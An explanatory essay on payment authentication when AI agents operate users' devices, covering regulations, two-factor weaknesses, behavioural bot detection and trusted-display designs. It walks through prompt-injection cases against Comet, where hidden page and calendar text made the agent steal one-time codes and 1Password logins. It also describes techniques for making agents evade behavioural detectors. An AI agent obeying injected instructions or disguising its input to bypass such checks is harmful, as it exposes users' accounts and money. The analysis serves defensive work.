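The September version of Doubao changed how the phone checks its owner. A dedicated button reads a fingerprint, and the assistant can then start a task without a second unlock, according to etnet's *豆包手機助手發布消費者版本，首款新機9月16日發售*. Global Times' *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* gives an example from the company in which a user asks for a car to the office, and the assistant confirms the address, picks a type of car and places the order. The fingerprint is good evidence of who gave the instruction, but it comes before the price, as in the second kind of confirmation, and here also before the agent has chosen what to buy.

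Alibaba's Qwen assistant uses interfaces inside Alibaba's own apps, including Taobao and Alipay, instead of tapping on other companies' screens. According to World Journal's *中國AI代理熱 引爆平台生態戰*, the assistant can book hotels and order takeaways once the user has authorised it, and it keeps a full log of what it did. A rival, StepFun's STEPX Neo, works through agreements with nearly a hundred companies, including Alipay. With these arrangements, an agent doesn't need to pass off simulated taps as a person's. The log records the agent's actions, but whether the user approved each purchase or only the assistant as a whole depends on what the user had to do before the agent started acting. Authority that a person grants in advance, within stated limits, is a separate mechanism with its own standards.

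### Who authorised the payment

At the end of W3C's walk-through of Secure Payment Confirmation, the bank knows "that the user has consented to the transaction". If an agent accepted the dialog, the bank knows only that the payment details were displayed and that something passed user verification. Whether that counts as the customer's authorisation is a legal question, and the answer may determine who bears the loss.

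The EU regulation on strong customer authentication sets security measures for banks but doesn't specify who bears a loss, and it is written on the assumption that the payer reads the prompt. Both sides could use its wording to argue over Mara's hijacked €84.20 payment. Mara could say that she was never made aware of the payee, which Article 5 requires her to be, and that the payee she agreed to was her electricity company. The bank could reply that it sent the correct details to her own device and got a valid code back, and that she chose to let software answer for her.

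The trojan cases are only partly comparable to Mara's. In both, there is a genuine code on record for a payment the customer never wanted, so a bank that treats the code as conclusive proof of consent would be wrong. But the trojan's victim was tricked into installing the software, while Mara installed hers on purpose and may have told it her PIN.

China also lacks mature rules for dividing responsibility among the bank, the user and the technology company, according to people in the industry cited by Lianhe Zaobao, who add that a mistaken transfer or share trade may be hard to undo. This partly explains the events of the autumn. Since either the bank or the technology company might have to pay for an agent's mistakes, banks have good reason to keep agents out and technology companies have good reason to stay away from banks.

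An agent can also lose money without anybody attacking it. If Mara's agent misreads the amount on the bill and sends €8,420 to the right company, the code is valid and she did ask for the bill to be paid. A prompt showing the amount would have caught the mistake if she had answered it herself.

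## Two-factor approval on the device the agent operates

A second factor, such as a code the bank sends to Mara's phone, protects her only if a thief who has her password can't easily get the code too. The password and the code may both be accessible on the laptop her agent operates.

### What a second factor adds

Suppose that in a year thieves learn the passwords of 2% of a bank's customers, and that they have a 2% chance of getting any customer's second factor. These figures are invented, but they show how the protection works. If the two losses are independent, the chance of both is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%. Thieves can then get into 4 accounts in every 10,000 instead of 200. If whatever exposes the password also exposes the second factor, the chance is close to 2% again, and the second factor has added almost nothing. In general:

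P(both) = P(password) × P(second factor, given that the thief has the password)

Most banks will be somewhere between these extremes. Say 50 of the 200 customers lost their passwords because someone controls the laptop that also receives their codes. The other 150 lost theirs elsewhere, such as in a breach at a shop where they used the same password. Thieves get into all 50 accounts in the first group and about 3 of the other 150, or 53 in 10,000 (0.53%). A code that is harder to steal in transit could protect at most those 3 accounts, and the bank has to move the second factor off the laptop to protect the 50.

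If someone hijacks Mara's agent, she is in the same position as those 50 customers. The chance of losing both factors is then the chance of a successful hijacking, however good each factor is. A code entered by an honest agent doesn't show that Mara was there, but requiring the code still keeps out a stranger who bought her password.

### What the agent must read or press

| Second factor | What an agent needs | Does a separate phone keep it out of reach? |
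|---|---|---|
| Code by SMS | To read the message and type the code | Yes, unless the messages also appear on the laptop |
| Code by email | To open the mailbox | Usually not, because the same mailbox opens in a browser |
| Code from an authenticator app | To read the code before it changes | Yes, unless the laptop has a copy of the app's key or can display the phone |
| Push approval | To press Approve | Yes, but the owner may press it without checking |
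| Number matching | To read a number on the sign-in page and type it into the approval app | Yes, but the owner may copy the number for a hijacked agent |
| Code filled in by a password manager | To trigger the filling | Not if the manager runs on the laptop; the manager must ask for something the agent lacks |

The table is based on what each method requires, and individual products may add obstacles. A cloud agent can't access Mara's texts or authenticator app, but if she has signed it in to her webmail, it can read emailed codes as easily as an agent on her laptop can.

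NIST's guidelines bar email for delivering these codes, although sites may send recovery codes by email. They allow SMS with restrictions, and they advise that a locked phone should show that a code has arrived but not the code itself. That advice protects Mara from someone who picks up her phone, but not from an agent reading a copy of the message on an unlocked laptop.

An authenticator app computes each code without receiving a message, using a secret key that it shares with the site, usually combined with the time. NIST requires time-based codes to change at least every two minutes, which gives a program plenty of time to copy six digits. NIST also lets owners export the secret key and store it in a service that syncs between devices. If Mara does that, her laptop can produce the same codes as her phone, so the agent doesn't need the phone.

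Push approval transfers no information between the two devices, so the agent only has to press the button. Number matching requires someone to enter a number from the sign-in page into the approval app. This is harder for a remote thief, because the number is on his screen and the app is on the user's phone. An agent that can see both on one laptop can copy the number across.

### Phones that the laptop can operate

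A phone also stops being separate if Mara connects it to her laptop. Phone Link, which Microsoft builds into Windows 10 and 11, shows a paired phone's texts and notifications on the computer and saves them in a database file there. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found an intrusion, active since at least January 2026, in which an unknown attacker's malware checked whether a victim's computer had an active Phone Link connection. Talos says the attacker could potentially have used that connection to read one-time codes without putting malware on the phone, but does not report that the attacker obtained any. An agent allowed to read Mara's files or see her screen would not need malware to read the codes.

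The owner can also operate the phone from a Mac. Apple's *iPhone Mirroring* says the Mac can use the iPhone's apps and notifications while the phone stays locked, so nobody nearby can use it to see what the owner is doing. That protects privacy, but it also means that Mara could not watch an agent using the phone, even with it beside her in the kitchen. MacRumors reports that if the owner chooses automatic authentication, an unlocked Mac connects without asking for a fingerprint or password. Popular Science's *How to mirror your iPhone on your Mac* notes that synced notifications appear on the Mac even when mirroring is off.

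Apple's *Optimizing your app for iPhone Mirroring* tells developers that requests for Face ID or Touch ID in their apps fail by default during mirroring, because the Mac cannot access the phone's sensors. An agent on the Mac therefore cannot approve requests in a banking app that insists on Face ID each time, but it can read codes from an authenticator app that simply displays them. If Mara has locked an app through the phone's own settings, the protection is weaker, because the Mac's Touch ID or password opens the app, according to iDownloadBlog's *How to see and control iPhone from Mac using iPhone Mirroring*, and an agent may know the password.

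The readme reproduced on Claude Marketplaces' *mirroir-mcp* page describes an open-source project that lets an AI agent see and tap an ordinary iPhone by mirroring its screen to a Mac, with nothing installed on the phone. This is the project's own account, but the method needs only what mirroring already offers a person at the Mac.

### The Comet one-time code

*Agentic Browser Security*, published by Chaikin and Sahib in August 2025, describes how a web page could make an agent fetch a one-time code that its user had not asked for. Chaikin and Sahib tested Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. They work for Brave, a browser company that was developing its own agent.

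In their demonstration, the user was signed in to Perplexity and Gmail. She opened a Reddit post with a comment that had instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag, pressed Comet's button for summarising the page, and did nothing more. Comet gave its model the text of the page without separating it from her request, and the model followed the hidden instructions. It looked up her email address in her Perplexity account, started a new sign-in with that address, and read the code that arrived in Gmail. It then posted both as a reply on Reddit, where the attacker could collect them and take over the account.

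Perplexity's sign-in needed only the address and the code, so the code was the only factor. A site that also asked for a password would have been harder to break into, unless the agent could get the password too. But the agent did carry the code out of a mailbox, which is the step that matters for two-factor sign-in, and it needed nothing outside the browser to do so. NIST's rule that a code expires within ten minutes and works only once would limit an attacker who checks Reddit only occasionally, but a program that watches for the reply could use the code within seconds.

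Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made a first fix, which proved incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that Perplexity had fixed the flaw, and Brave published the details a week later. Tests after publication showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* covers reports of such problems from several research organisations between August and October.

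Chaikin and Sahib propose, among other remedies, that the browser always ask the user before a sensitive step, such as sending an email. That might well have stopped the reply on Reddit, provided the agent could not press the confirmation button itself.

### Prompt fatigue

Putting the approval on a separate phone that isn't mirrored to the agent's device brings a person back into the process. The protection then depends on how that person responds to the prompt.

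Prompt fatigue, which NIST calls authentication fatigue, is the tendency to approve a request just to make the requests stop. An attacker who already has the password can exploit it by starting one sign-in after another, each of which sends a prompt to the owner's phone. If the owner had an independent 5% chance of approving each prompt, the chance of at least one approval in 20 prompts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real responses aren't independent, because repeated prompts make some people suspicious and lead others to give in.

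To make people look before approving, some services showed a number on both the sign-in page and the phone, and the owner was supposed to compare the two before pressing Approve. NIST no longer accepts this method. Its *Change Log* lists the ban among the changes in the current edition of its guidelines, published in July 2025. NIST's reason is that people are more likely to approve without comparing the numbers, as fatigue attacks had shown. Someone must now transfer a secret between the phone and the sign-in page, in either direction, by typing it or using something like a QR code. Choosing the right number from a short list does not count, because a guess from a list of three is right a third of the time. NIST also advises services to limit how many prompts they send.

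Making Mara copy a number from the screen to her phone works well against a distant attacker, because she can't see the number on the attacker's screen. But if hidden text in an email makes an agent on her own laptop start a sign-in or a money transfer, the number appears on her own screen. She might come back to the laptop, read the number and type it into her phone. NIST wants this step to assure that the person is "actively participating in the session", but here she only copies a number for a session that the agent is running.

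Agents also make suspicious prompts harder to notice. Someone who gets a prompt while cooking dinner would normally suspect that another person is trying to sign in to their account. But if Mara has left an agent working, she expects prompts at odd moments.

### What the rules mean by independent

The EU and NIST both require some separation between factors, but neither requires two devices.

Article 9 of the European Commission's regulation on strong customer authentication requires that a breach of one factor not compromise the reliability of the others. A bank that uses a multi-purpose device such as a phone must reduce the risk from that device being compromised. Its measures must include separated secure execution environments, which are protected areas where software can run apart from the rest of the device. The bank must also have ways to ensure that nobody has altered the software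 or the device, and to limit the damage if somebody has.

A consultancy asked whether the requirement for separated environments stops a bank from putting authentication and ordinary banking in one app. The European Banking Authority answered in *Mobile Banking Services and SCA in the same app* that it doesn't, and that the requirement concerns the two factors themselves. Banks remain responsible for meeting it.

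Whether an agent undermines this independence depends on how one reads the article, which describes independence "in terms of technology, algorithms and parameters". On a narrow reading, the factors stay independent even with an agent on the phone, as long as learning the PIN doesn't reveal the secret key in the phone's protected hardware. A check for tampering would also find nothing wrong, because the agent reads the screen and presses the buttons without altering the bank's app. On a broader reading, no single failure should give someone both factors, and a hijacked agent would do so. The text supports the narrow reading better, but the broader one is closer to the reason for having two factors. Singapore's banks went beyond checking for altered software when they blocked their apps from opening on phones where another app could press the buttons.

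Under the same regulation, after a customer signs in to a bank account online, the bank may also allow at most five minutes without activity by the payer. This limit relies on clicks stopping when the person leaves. If an agent keeps opening pages, the bank's server registers that as activity, so Mara's session can stay open long after she has left.

NIST's guidelines allow both channels to end on the same device, provided that the device doesn't leak information from one to the other without the participation of the person signing in. An agent that reads a code in Mara's messages and types it into her browser moves information from one channel to the other. She participated in the sense that she asked for the bill to be paid, but if that is enough, the condition excludes very little that an invited agent might do.

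### A fingerprint between the agent and the password

A password manager such as 1Password can store a site's password and also generate its two-factor codes. The codes still help against a thief who learned the password in a breach elsewhere, but anyone who gets into the unlocked vault has both factors.

A hijacked agent can itself get into a user's accounts. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on Comet users who had 1Password's browser extension installed and unlocked. The attacker sent a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions, and the user only had to ask Comet to deal with the meeting. The extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and signed the browser in to the user's vault on the web, so the agent could open a stored login and send it to the attacker. In a second version, the agent changed the 1Password account's password and sent the attacker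 what he needed to take over the account. According to Zenity Labs, two-factor sign-in on the 1Password account would have stopped this takeover, because the attacker would have lacked the second factor on his own machine. It would not have stopped the agent from reading logins in a vault that was already open.

Zenity Labs reported the attack to both companies on 3 November 2025. 1Password treated it as a risk of AI browsers in general rather than a flaw in its product, but added settings that turn off the automatic sign-in and ask the owner before filling in a password. Neither setting was on by default. Perplexity made its agent ask for confirmation more often and let users block it from chosen sites.

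1Password's integration with Claude, which came up in the section on passkeys, is a newer design meant for agents. Cohen and Culea (2026), in *1Password for Claude*, announced it in July. It runs on Macs, and it works like this:

1. The Claude desktop app pairs with 1Password once. 1Password uses the operating system's code-signing check to confirm that the app comes from Anthropic.
2. When Claude reaches a login page, it asks for a credential and can give a reason. 1Password treats that request as an unproven claim and displays it as plain text.
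3. The owner sees which login Claude wants, can choose another or refuse, and confirms with a biometric.
4. Claude stops reading the page. 1Password fills in the password and any one-time code, but only if the page matches the website saved with that login.
5. 1Password submits the form and checks that it went through. If it didn't, 1Password clears the fields before Claude looks at the page again.

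While an agent drives a browser tab, 1Password also removes its own buttons and suggestions from the page, so the agent can't click on them. The company calls this Agentic Mode, and it works even for people who have not set up the integration.

A page with hidden instructions can't make Claude reveal a password or code that never entered its memory, and a phishing site gets nothing because its address doesn't match. But the protection covers only what 1Password holds. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* lists logins and authenticator-type codes as the supported items, so a code that arrives by SMS or email is as exposed as before. 1Password also says that an attacker who can already run programs under the owner's account on the Mac could interfere with its checks.

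The design doesn't govern what Claude does after it signs in. 1Password lists this as an accepted risk and leaves it to the safeguards of the agent's maker. Engadget's *You can now grant Claude access to your 1Password credentials* notes that Claude can then work through several steps on several signed-in sites without a credential prompt at each one. In one of Cohen and Culea's examples, a small business owner asks for a summary of her revenue on Stripe, a payments service. Claude writes the reason for using the login, she approves it with her fingerprint, and 1Password supplies the password and the code. Claude then reads the figures. Stripe has received two correct factors, and its session may also allow Claude to issue refunds, although she approved only the use of the login.

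Stripe could ask for a fresh code before a refund, but the extension might fill it in without another fingerprint from the owner. According to 1Password, an approved item stays available to that agent session until the session ends, for up to nine hours. Anthropic's instructions, however, say that 1Password shows the request each time Claude needs a login. In that case the owner would get a prompt naming the Stripe login and whatever reason Claude gave, but neither company's description requires the prompt to mention a refund.

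## Telling agent input from human input by behaviour

By the time a payment request reaches Mara's bank, any mark her laptop put on the click is usually gone. The bank can still look at how fast somebody typed, where the pointer went and how long each step took, and compare this with what people and programs normally do. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) sorts such traces into four layers. A server can see three of them by itself: request timing, how the browser sets up its encrypted connection, and the form of the requests. To see the fourth, behaviour inside the page, the site needs a script that records and reports events.

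A site can also design its pages to bring out differences between agent and human behaviour. On one test page in *Whose Agent Are You?*, a button appears only when the pointer hovers over the panel around it. A visitor who presses the button without hovering has probably found it in the page's code.

### Taps and swipes on a phone

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Test on Screen*, compared how people and AI agents use a touchscreen. They recorded young men, young women, middle-aged people and elderly people using 21 apps for social media, shopping, video, travel planning, and office work and learning. The five agent set-ups they recorded were UI-TARS, AgentCPM, AutoGLM, Mobile-Agent-E with GPT-4o, and Mobile-Agent-E with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the recordings came from the same model of phone.

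The researchers calculated 24 features of each touch movement, including its speed, acceleration, length, duration, start and end points, and deviation from a straight line. The last feature was nearly enough by itself, because the agents swiped in straight lines and people don't. A simple cut-off on it told them apart about 99% of the time or better. A person's finger stays on the glass for 0.05 to 0.10 seconds during a tap, while an agent's tap lasted almost no time. Agents also paused while the AI model computed the next step, typically for 5 to 10 seconds with UI-TARS and 50 to 80 seconds with Mobile-Agent-E.

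Zhu and colleagues tested two kinds of detector. The simple kind applies a cut-off to one measurement, such as the length of a tap. The other kind is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. They trained two classifiers on all 24 features: a support vector machine and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Against unmodified agents, the support vector machine was 98–99% accurate and XGBoost 99.5–100%, where guessing would give 50%. Cut-offs for tap length were at least 98% accurate, and those for the gaps between actions were 80–92% accurate.

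The researchers then made the agents' swipes, taps and pauses look more human. This defeated most of the simple checks. Accuracy on tap length fell to 61–63%, and accuracy on gaps to 50–60%. XGBoost held up much better:

| Apps | XGBoost, unmodified agents | XGBoost, swipes and taps imitated | Task success, unmodified | Task success, swipes and taps imitated | Task success, pauses filled as well |
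|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 100% | 97.7% | 48% | 56% | 45% |
| Shopping | 100% | 98.9% | 81% | 71% | 60% |
| Video | 100% | 99.5% | 61% | 84% | 75% |
| Travel planning | 99.5% | 99.1% | 75% | 71% | 15% |
| Office and learning | 100% | 99.3% | 58% | 52% | 29% |

XGBoost never fell below 94.5% in any variation Zhu and colleagues tried, including changes made to recordings afterwards. They conclude that agents can become highly human-like without performing worse, but their figures support this only for single features, not for the best detector.

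Filling the pauses reduced task success the most. The agent's plan didn't account for changes its filler movements might have made to the screen, so the plan stopped matching the screen, and success at travel planning fell from 75% to 15%. The fillers were also repetitive, which made the agents' swipes easier to detect again. Some of the other changes in task success are probably due to chance. For example, success with a video app rose from 61% to 84%, though there is no obvious reason why more human-looking swipes would help there.

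The human data is uneven, with young men making about 65% of the swipes and elderly people about 5%. The AI models are also older than the ones people use now, and a faster model would leave shorter pauses.

The most important limit for presence checks is that the strongest results come from swipes, which leave a path to analyse, while pressing Pay is a single tap. Zhu and colleagues define a tap as an action with fewer than five recorded touch points, so it has hardly any path. The check they report for taps uses length, and its result fell to 61–63% after imitation.

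### Browsers, pointers and typing

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran a similar comparison on the web. They built a test site where visitors booked a flight, shopped and replied in a forum, and ran each of seven agents through it 1,000 times. Five were commercial products (ChatGPT Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Manus) and two were open-source projects (Browser Use and Skyvern). For comparison, 56 students contributed 546 sessions on their own computers.

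The researchers first tried browser fingerprints, which are combinations of properties a browser reports, such as screen size, fonts and time zone. Classifiers using only fingerprints had an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms. Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use had identical fingerprints because they ran in similar browsers on the same Mac. Likewise, the fingerprint of an agent in Mara's browser would mostly describe her laptop.

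Detection based on behaviour alone scored 0.999. All seven agents jumped the pointer straight to its target and clicked, rather than moving it across the page as people do. Atlas, ChatGPT Agent and Comet pasted text into fields, and Claude for Chrome normally filled a whole field at once. Manus typed, but with about a millisecond between keys. ChatGPT Agent's browser sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac while the agent pasted with the Windows shortcut.

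These scores depended on training the classifier on the same tasks used to test it. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the remaining one, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Some of that fall comes from mistaking one agent for another, which matters less to a bank that only wants to know whether a person is there. Adding fingerprints brought the score back to at least 0.93, but this may overstate how well the method works, since each agent ran on the same few machines. The score levelled off after about a minute with both kinds of evidence, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone.

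Wang and colleagues also switched on the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. Only Manus couldn't finish the tasks, and the researchers think this is because it identifies itself. They didn't test Cloudflare's paid products.

Agents may be hard to detect partly because many detectors sort visitors into only two groups, people and bots. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* reports tests of four such classifiers on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome. Three of them classified 30%, 34.5% and 39.1% of the sessions as human. The fourth detected them all, but it relied on coincidences such as missing scroll events. When the researchers added "agent" as a separate group, their classifiers identified every agent session in the test data. Two of the six researchers work for a security company, Kontext. The human data came from people solving puzzles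 to prove they were human, while Claude did ten different tasks, so the classifiers could have partly learned to tell the tasks apart.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. In 2025 this was still largely true of the newer kinds. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) reports that people solved 93.3% of its puzzles and that every AI model tested solved far fewer. The test left out distorted text and simple picture sorting because ordinary image-recognition software could already solve them.

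Models improved quickly. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports that, without special training, GPT-5.4 solved 56.8% of a different set of CAPTCHAs and Gemini 3 Flash solved 59.9%. An open Qwen model went from 39.3% to 84.2% after training on CAPTCHAs.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on a clean page, 79% when distracting material surrounded the puzzle, and 62% of the harder versions. The study then added a check on how the model reached its answer, for instance whether it had dragged a slider continuously. On the eight kinds of puzzle that supported this check, Opus's score fell from 88% to 24%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score under the check, at 45%. In many cases the model found the right answer but didn't enter it in a way that the check accepted. The check ran in a simulation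 with fixed rules, so it shows little about commercial CAPTCHA services, and AI companies have since released stronger models.

Designers can respond with new puzzles. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) describes a set that the agents of the time failed by a wide margin. The agents often looked at the right part of the page but pressed Submit when they should have dragged or rotated something. That seems like a habit training could correct, as it did with the Qwen model on other puzzles.

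Making puzzles harder also burdens people. At a success rate of 93.3%, a person fails about one puzzle in fifteen, and the site loses a customer or reader each time someone gives up. As with a passkey sign-in, Mara could also solve the puzzle herself and then leave the agent to carry on.

### Imitation against a fixed detector

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* also reports results for five levels of evasion, from none to replaying real people's pointer movements. The classifiers with an agent category caught every agent session at every level. They were detecting Playwright, the automation library that carried out the AI model's actions, rather than recognisable behaviour by the model itself. Playwright doesn't produce the stream of raw pointer events that a real mouse does, and replaying human movements doesn't add them.

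That result, from July 2026, holds only for agents that leave such traces. In November, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) reported in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that their purpose-built agent's behaviour passed as human on detectors released by other researchers. The timing between its actions could still help defenders detect it.

Few people would go to that trouble to pay an electricity bill. Wang and colleagues found no sign that the agents in their study were trying to avoid detection. A detector built on today's agents will therefore find Mara's agent easily but may miss one that a criminal has built to get past it, which is the one fraud prevention most needs to catch.

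Criminals already use malware that imitates human typing. ThreatFabric's *New Android Malware Herodotus Mimics Human Behaviour to Evade Detection* (2025) describes a banking trojan that enters text one character at a time, with random pauses of 0.3 to 3 seconds. Trojans normally enter a whole account number at once, which avoids typing errors but looks automated to the bank. Herodotus was active in Italy and Brazil, and its developer was offering it for rent while still working on it. It can also cover the victim's screen with a message asking them to wait while the bank checks their details.

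ThreatFabric sells fraud detection, so it has a commercial interest in its advice to combine behavioural checks with checks for malware on the device. It infers the purpose of the pauses from the code and doesn't report whether they fooled any bank. But many financial institutions do look for bots by analysing typing rhythm, touch pressure and swipes, according to Biometric Update's *New Android trojan tries to act human to steal your money*.

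ThreatFabric expects that simple checks on typing speed may be fooled, but that systems which learn each customer's habits will notice the change. That is plausible, since somebody who has typed quickly for years would stand out if they began pausing for two seconds between digits. However, learning those habits reduces customers' privacy. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, estimates that a person's touch gestures carry roughly 20 bits of information, in principle enough to pick one person out of about a million (2²⁰). The survey also notes that typing patterns can link a person's activity across devices, so a bank that could recognise Mara's typing would hold data that could identify her elsewhere.

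A profile of a user's behaviour might not keep out an agent on that user's own laptop for long. Zhu and colleagues expect agents to learn to copy their user's habits, and an agent with access to the whole device is well placed to record them.

### How often a flag is right

Accuracy figures from a laboratory also say little about how often a detector's alarms are right in practice, because that depends on how many agents there are among the visitors. Suppose a bank's detector catches 95% of agent sessions and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. These figures are invented, but they are modest compared with the results above. In 10,000 sessions, the bank would see:

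| | 1% of sessions are agents | 20% of sessions are agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 100 | 2,000 |
| Agents flagged | 95 | 1,900 |
| Human sessions | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| Humans flagged | 198 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are right | 95 / 293 = 32% | 1,900 / 2,060 = 92% |

The detector is the same in both columns. When agents are rare, even a small error rate among the many humans produces more flags than the agents do. In general, if the detector catches a share *c* of agents and wrongly flags a share *w* of humans, and agents make up a share *p* of all sessions, then:

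P(agent, given a flag) = *cp* / (*cp* + *w*(1 − *p*))

If 1% of sessions are agents, the bank can wrongly flag only about 0.11% of human sessions, or one in 940, for 90% of its flags to be right. Showing that a detector is that good would be hard. If a test on *n* independent human sessions produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Wang and colleagues held back a fifth of their data for testing, including about 109 human sessions, and their best classifier made no mistakes. Its true false-alarm rate could therefore be almost 3%. To show that the rate was no higher than 0.11%, they would have needed about 2,800 human sessions without an error, preferably from 2,800 different people.

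The bank also has to know *p*, which varies from site to site and will change as agents spread. Published traffic figures don't help much. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate from Cloudflare, which sells bot detection, that AI bots made up 8.7% of requests for web pages in 2025. But that figure includes crawlers, which collect pages for AI companies and don't sign in to bank accounts.

Whether a 32% hit rate is acceptable depends on what the flag triggers. If the bank asks for another confirmation, 198 people in 10,000 are slightly annoyed. If it freezes the account, the detector does more harm to customers than to agents. Occasional mistakes matter much less for a site that wants to slow down mass sign-ups, or a shop that wants to estimate how much of its traffic comes from agents.

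### People who look like agents

A false-alarm rate of 2% could mean that the detector flags each of the bank's customers on one visit in fifty, or that it flags the same 2% of customers every time. The second is more likely, because some people's input always differs from the average. Dictation software can enter a whole sentence at once, as an agent does. A person who uses switch control leaves no pointer path, and the software may press the exact centre of each button. The overall rate could look low even if the detector flagged these customers on every visit.

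The studies above can't show how common this is. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that undergraduates are a narrow sample, and Zhu and colleagues used only one phone model, so they couldn't show how much ordinary touches vary from phone to phone. A classifier may also fail to recognise someone as human if they use a remote desktop, a cheap tablet or a stylus. A detector could label such cases uncertain instead of classifying them as human or agent, but the bank would then have to decide how to treat those people.

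People also do some of the things agents do. They paste account numbers to avoid mistakes, and password managers fill in fields for them. A check that treated pasting as a sign of automation would penalise careful customers.

Many sessions mix human and agent input, so neither "human" nor "agent" describes them correctly. Mara might sign in and look at her balance, let the agent fill in the payment form, then correct a digit herself and press Pay. A detector that gives one verdict per session could label this one "agent" because the agent produced most of the events, even though Mara pressed Pay. If Mara did everything except press Pay, the detector would probably label the session "human".

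A detector could instead label each event, but it would have much less evidence per event. The classifier in Wang and colleagues' study needed about a minute of activity to reach its best score, and an agent that takes over just before the payment would have finished by then. The bank could lengthen the confirmation step, for instance by adding a slider and analysing the path of the drag. That would give it more evidence against ordinary agents, but it would also make the step harder for people who have tremors or use switches.

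### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even a detector that never made a mistake would, like any test of whether a human produced the input, return "agent" both when Mara's agent pays her electricity bill and when a hijacked agent pays a thief.

Zhu and colleagues expect detection to move from "whose hand is moving" to "whose brain is thinking", with detectors looking for signs of curiosity, distraction or hesitation over a longer period. This might well distinguish a person who is browsing from an agent that goes straight to its goal. It doesn't help with authorisation, because an agent goes straight to its goal whether it is working for Mara or for an attacker.

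A "human" result also doesn't show that a payment is legitimate. A caller who claims to work for the bank's fraud department can talk Mara through moving her savings to a "safe" account. She types the thief's account number on her own laptop, with her usual typing rhythm and pointer movements, so even a detector with a complete profile of her habits would find nothing wrong. A bank that used such a detector to decide which payments to allow would refuse the electricity bill payment that Mara asked her agent to make, but allow the transfer to the thief.

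## Gestures bound to hardware and to a trusted display

A bank would have less need to study Mara's typing if her laptop could collect a gesture that no program on it can produce. That requires a trusted path, a route from button or sensor to verifier that ordinary software can't imitate or alter. An agent that controls the whole laptop counts as ordinary software here, so a good trusted path stops it from answering in Mara's place, whether it is honest or hijacked.

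### Three parts that software must not reach

An approval depends on the sensor that registers the gesture, the display that shows what the person is approving, and the key that signs the result. Suppose Mara is approving her €84.20 electricity bill while a hostile program runs on the same machine. What the program can do depends on which parts are out of its reach:

| Parts out of reach | What the program can still do |
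|---|---|
| Sensor only | Copy the signing key and sign a payment without any touch |
| Display only | Let Mara read the right details, then press OK itself or sign something else |
| Signing key only | Get the key to sign any payment, because software can supply the press |
| Display and sensor | Let Mara approve the right payment, then sign a different one with a copied key |
| Display and signing key | Press OK on a payment that Mara hasn't read |
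| Sensor and signing key | Show Mara the €84.20 bill while the key waits to sign another payment |

The connections between the sensor, display and key also matter. If the sensor reports to the key through the operating system, a program running there can report a touch that never happened. If the display and the key receive their data separately, a program can send them different data.

### Not-a-Bot

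Researchers built part of such a path long before AI agents were a concern. In *Not-a-Bot* (2009), Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to separate email that people had sent from spam sent by malware on their computers.

One system puts a small program called an attester underneath the operating system. A security chip in the PC releases the attester's signing key only if nobody has altered the attester. The attester reads the keyboard and mouse directly, so a click that another program injects into the operating system never reaches it. To send a message, an email program gives the attester a hash of the message. The attester signs the hash if it has detected a key press or mouse click recently, for instance within the last second. A mail server can then filter signed messages less strictly than the rest.

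The researchers thought the best evidence would come from taking over the screen and asking the user about each message. They rejected this because people find such prompts annoying and end up always clicking OK. They also considered checking whether the user had recently typed the words in the message, but people switch windows and rewrite sentences too often for that to be simple. They settled on timing as a compromise, which protects the sensor and the signing key but doesn't show the user anything.

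Malware can therefore wait until the user is typing and get its own message signed. Gummadi and colleagues limited signing to one signature per second and estimated the effect from a month of keyboard and mouse records from 328 volunteers at Intel. Even if the malware timed its requests perfectly, the system cut the spam that got past a filter by more than 92%, and the filter lost no legitimate email. The system cut fraudulent ad clicks by 87%. These figures come from combining the volunteers' records with recorded spam and malware traffic, not from people using the system. Each signature took less than 10 milliseconds, and the attester was about 500 lines of code within a trusted base of 30,000 lines.

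A rate limit suits spam, where the harm grows with the number of messages, but a thief needs only one payment. If Mara is typing a letter while her hijacked agent pays a stranger in another window, the attester would sign the payment because she is typing. If she is away from the computer, it would refuse to sign, even for an honest agent.

The design allowed for software that works unattended, such as a script that sends email at night. The user pressed a reserved key combination and entered the number of messages to approve in advance. The attester kept these approvals in its own memory, but malware that impersonated the script could use them up.

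Not-a-Bot seems never to have been adopted outside research. Every user would have needed the attester installed beneath the operating system, which Gummadi and colleagues acknowledged could be a high barrier. They also assumed that owners might be careless but wouldn't tamper with their own hardware. That assumption is less safe when the owner wants software to act for her.

### VButton

Li, Luo and colleagues (2018) added a trusted display in *VButton*, so that a server could verify that a human had started an operation on a phone and had intended it. They conceded that technology can hardly ensure intention, and settled for showing the user correct information and requiring explicit confirmation. Some of them had earlier worked on *AdAttester* (2015), which did something similar for clicks on adverts.

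VButton relies on TrustZone, a feature of the ARM processors in most phones. TrustZone divides the processor's work into a "normal world", where Android and its apps run, and a "secure world" with a small operating system of its own. The secure world can take the touchscreen away from Android for a while. An approval goes like this:

1. The app asks the service's server for a picture that describes the operation, such as a transfer with its amount and payee.
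2. The server draws the picture, signs it and sends it to the app, which passes it to the secure world.
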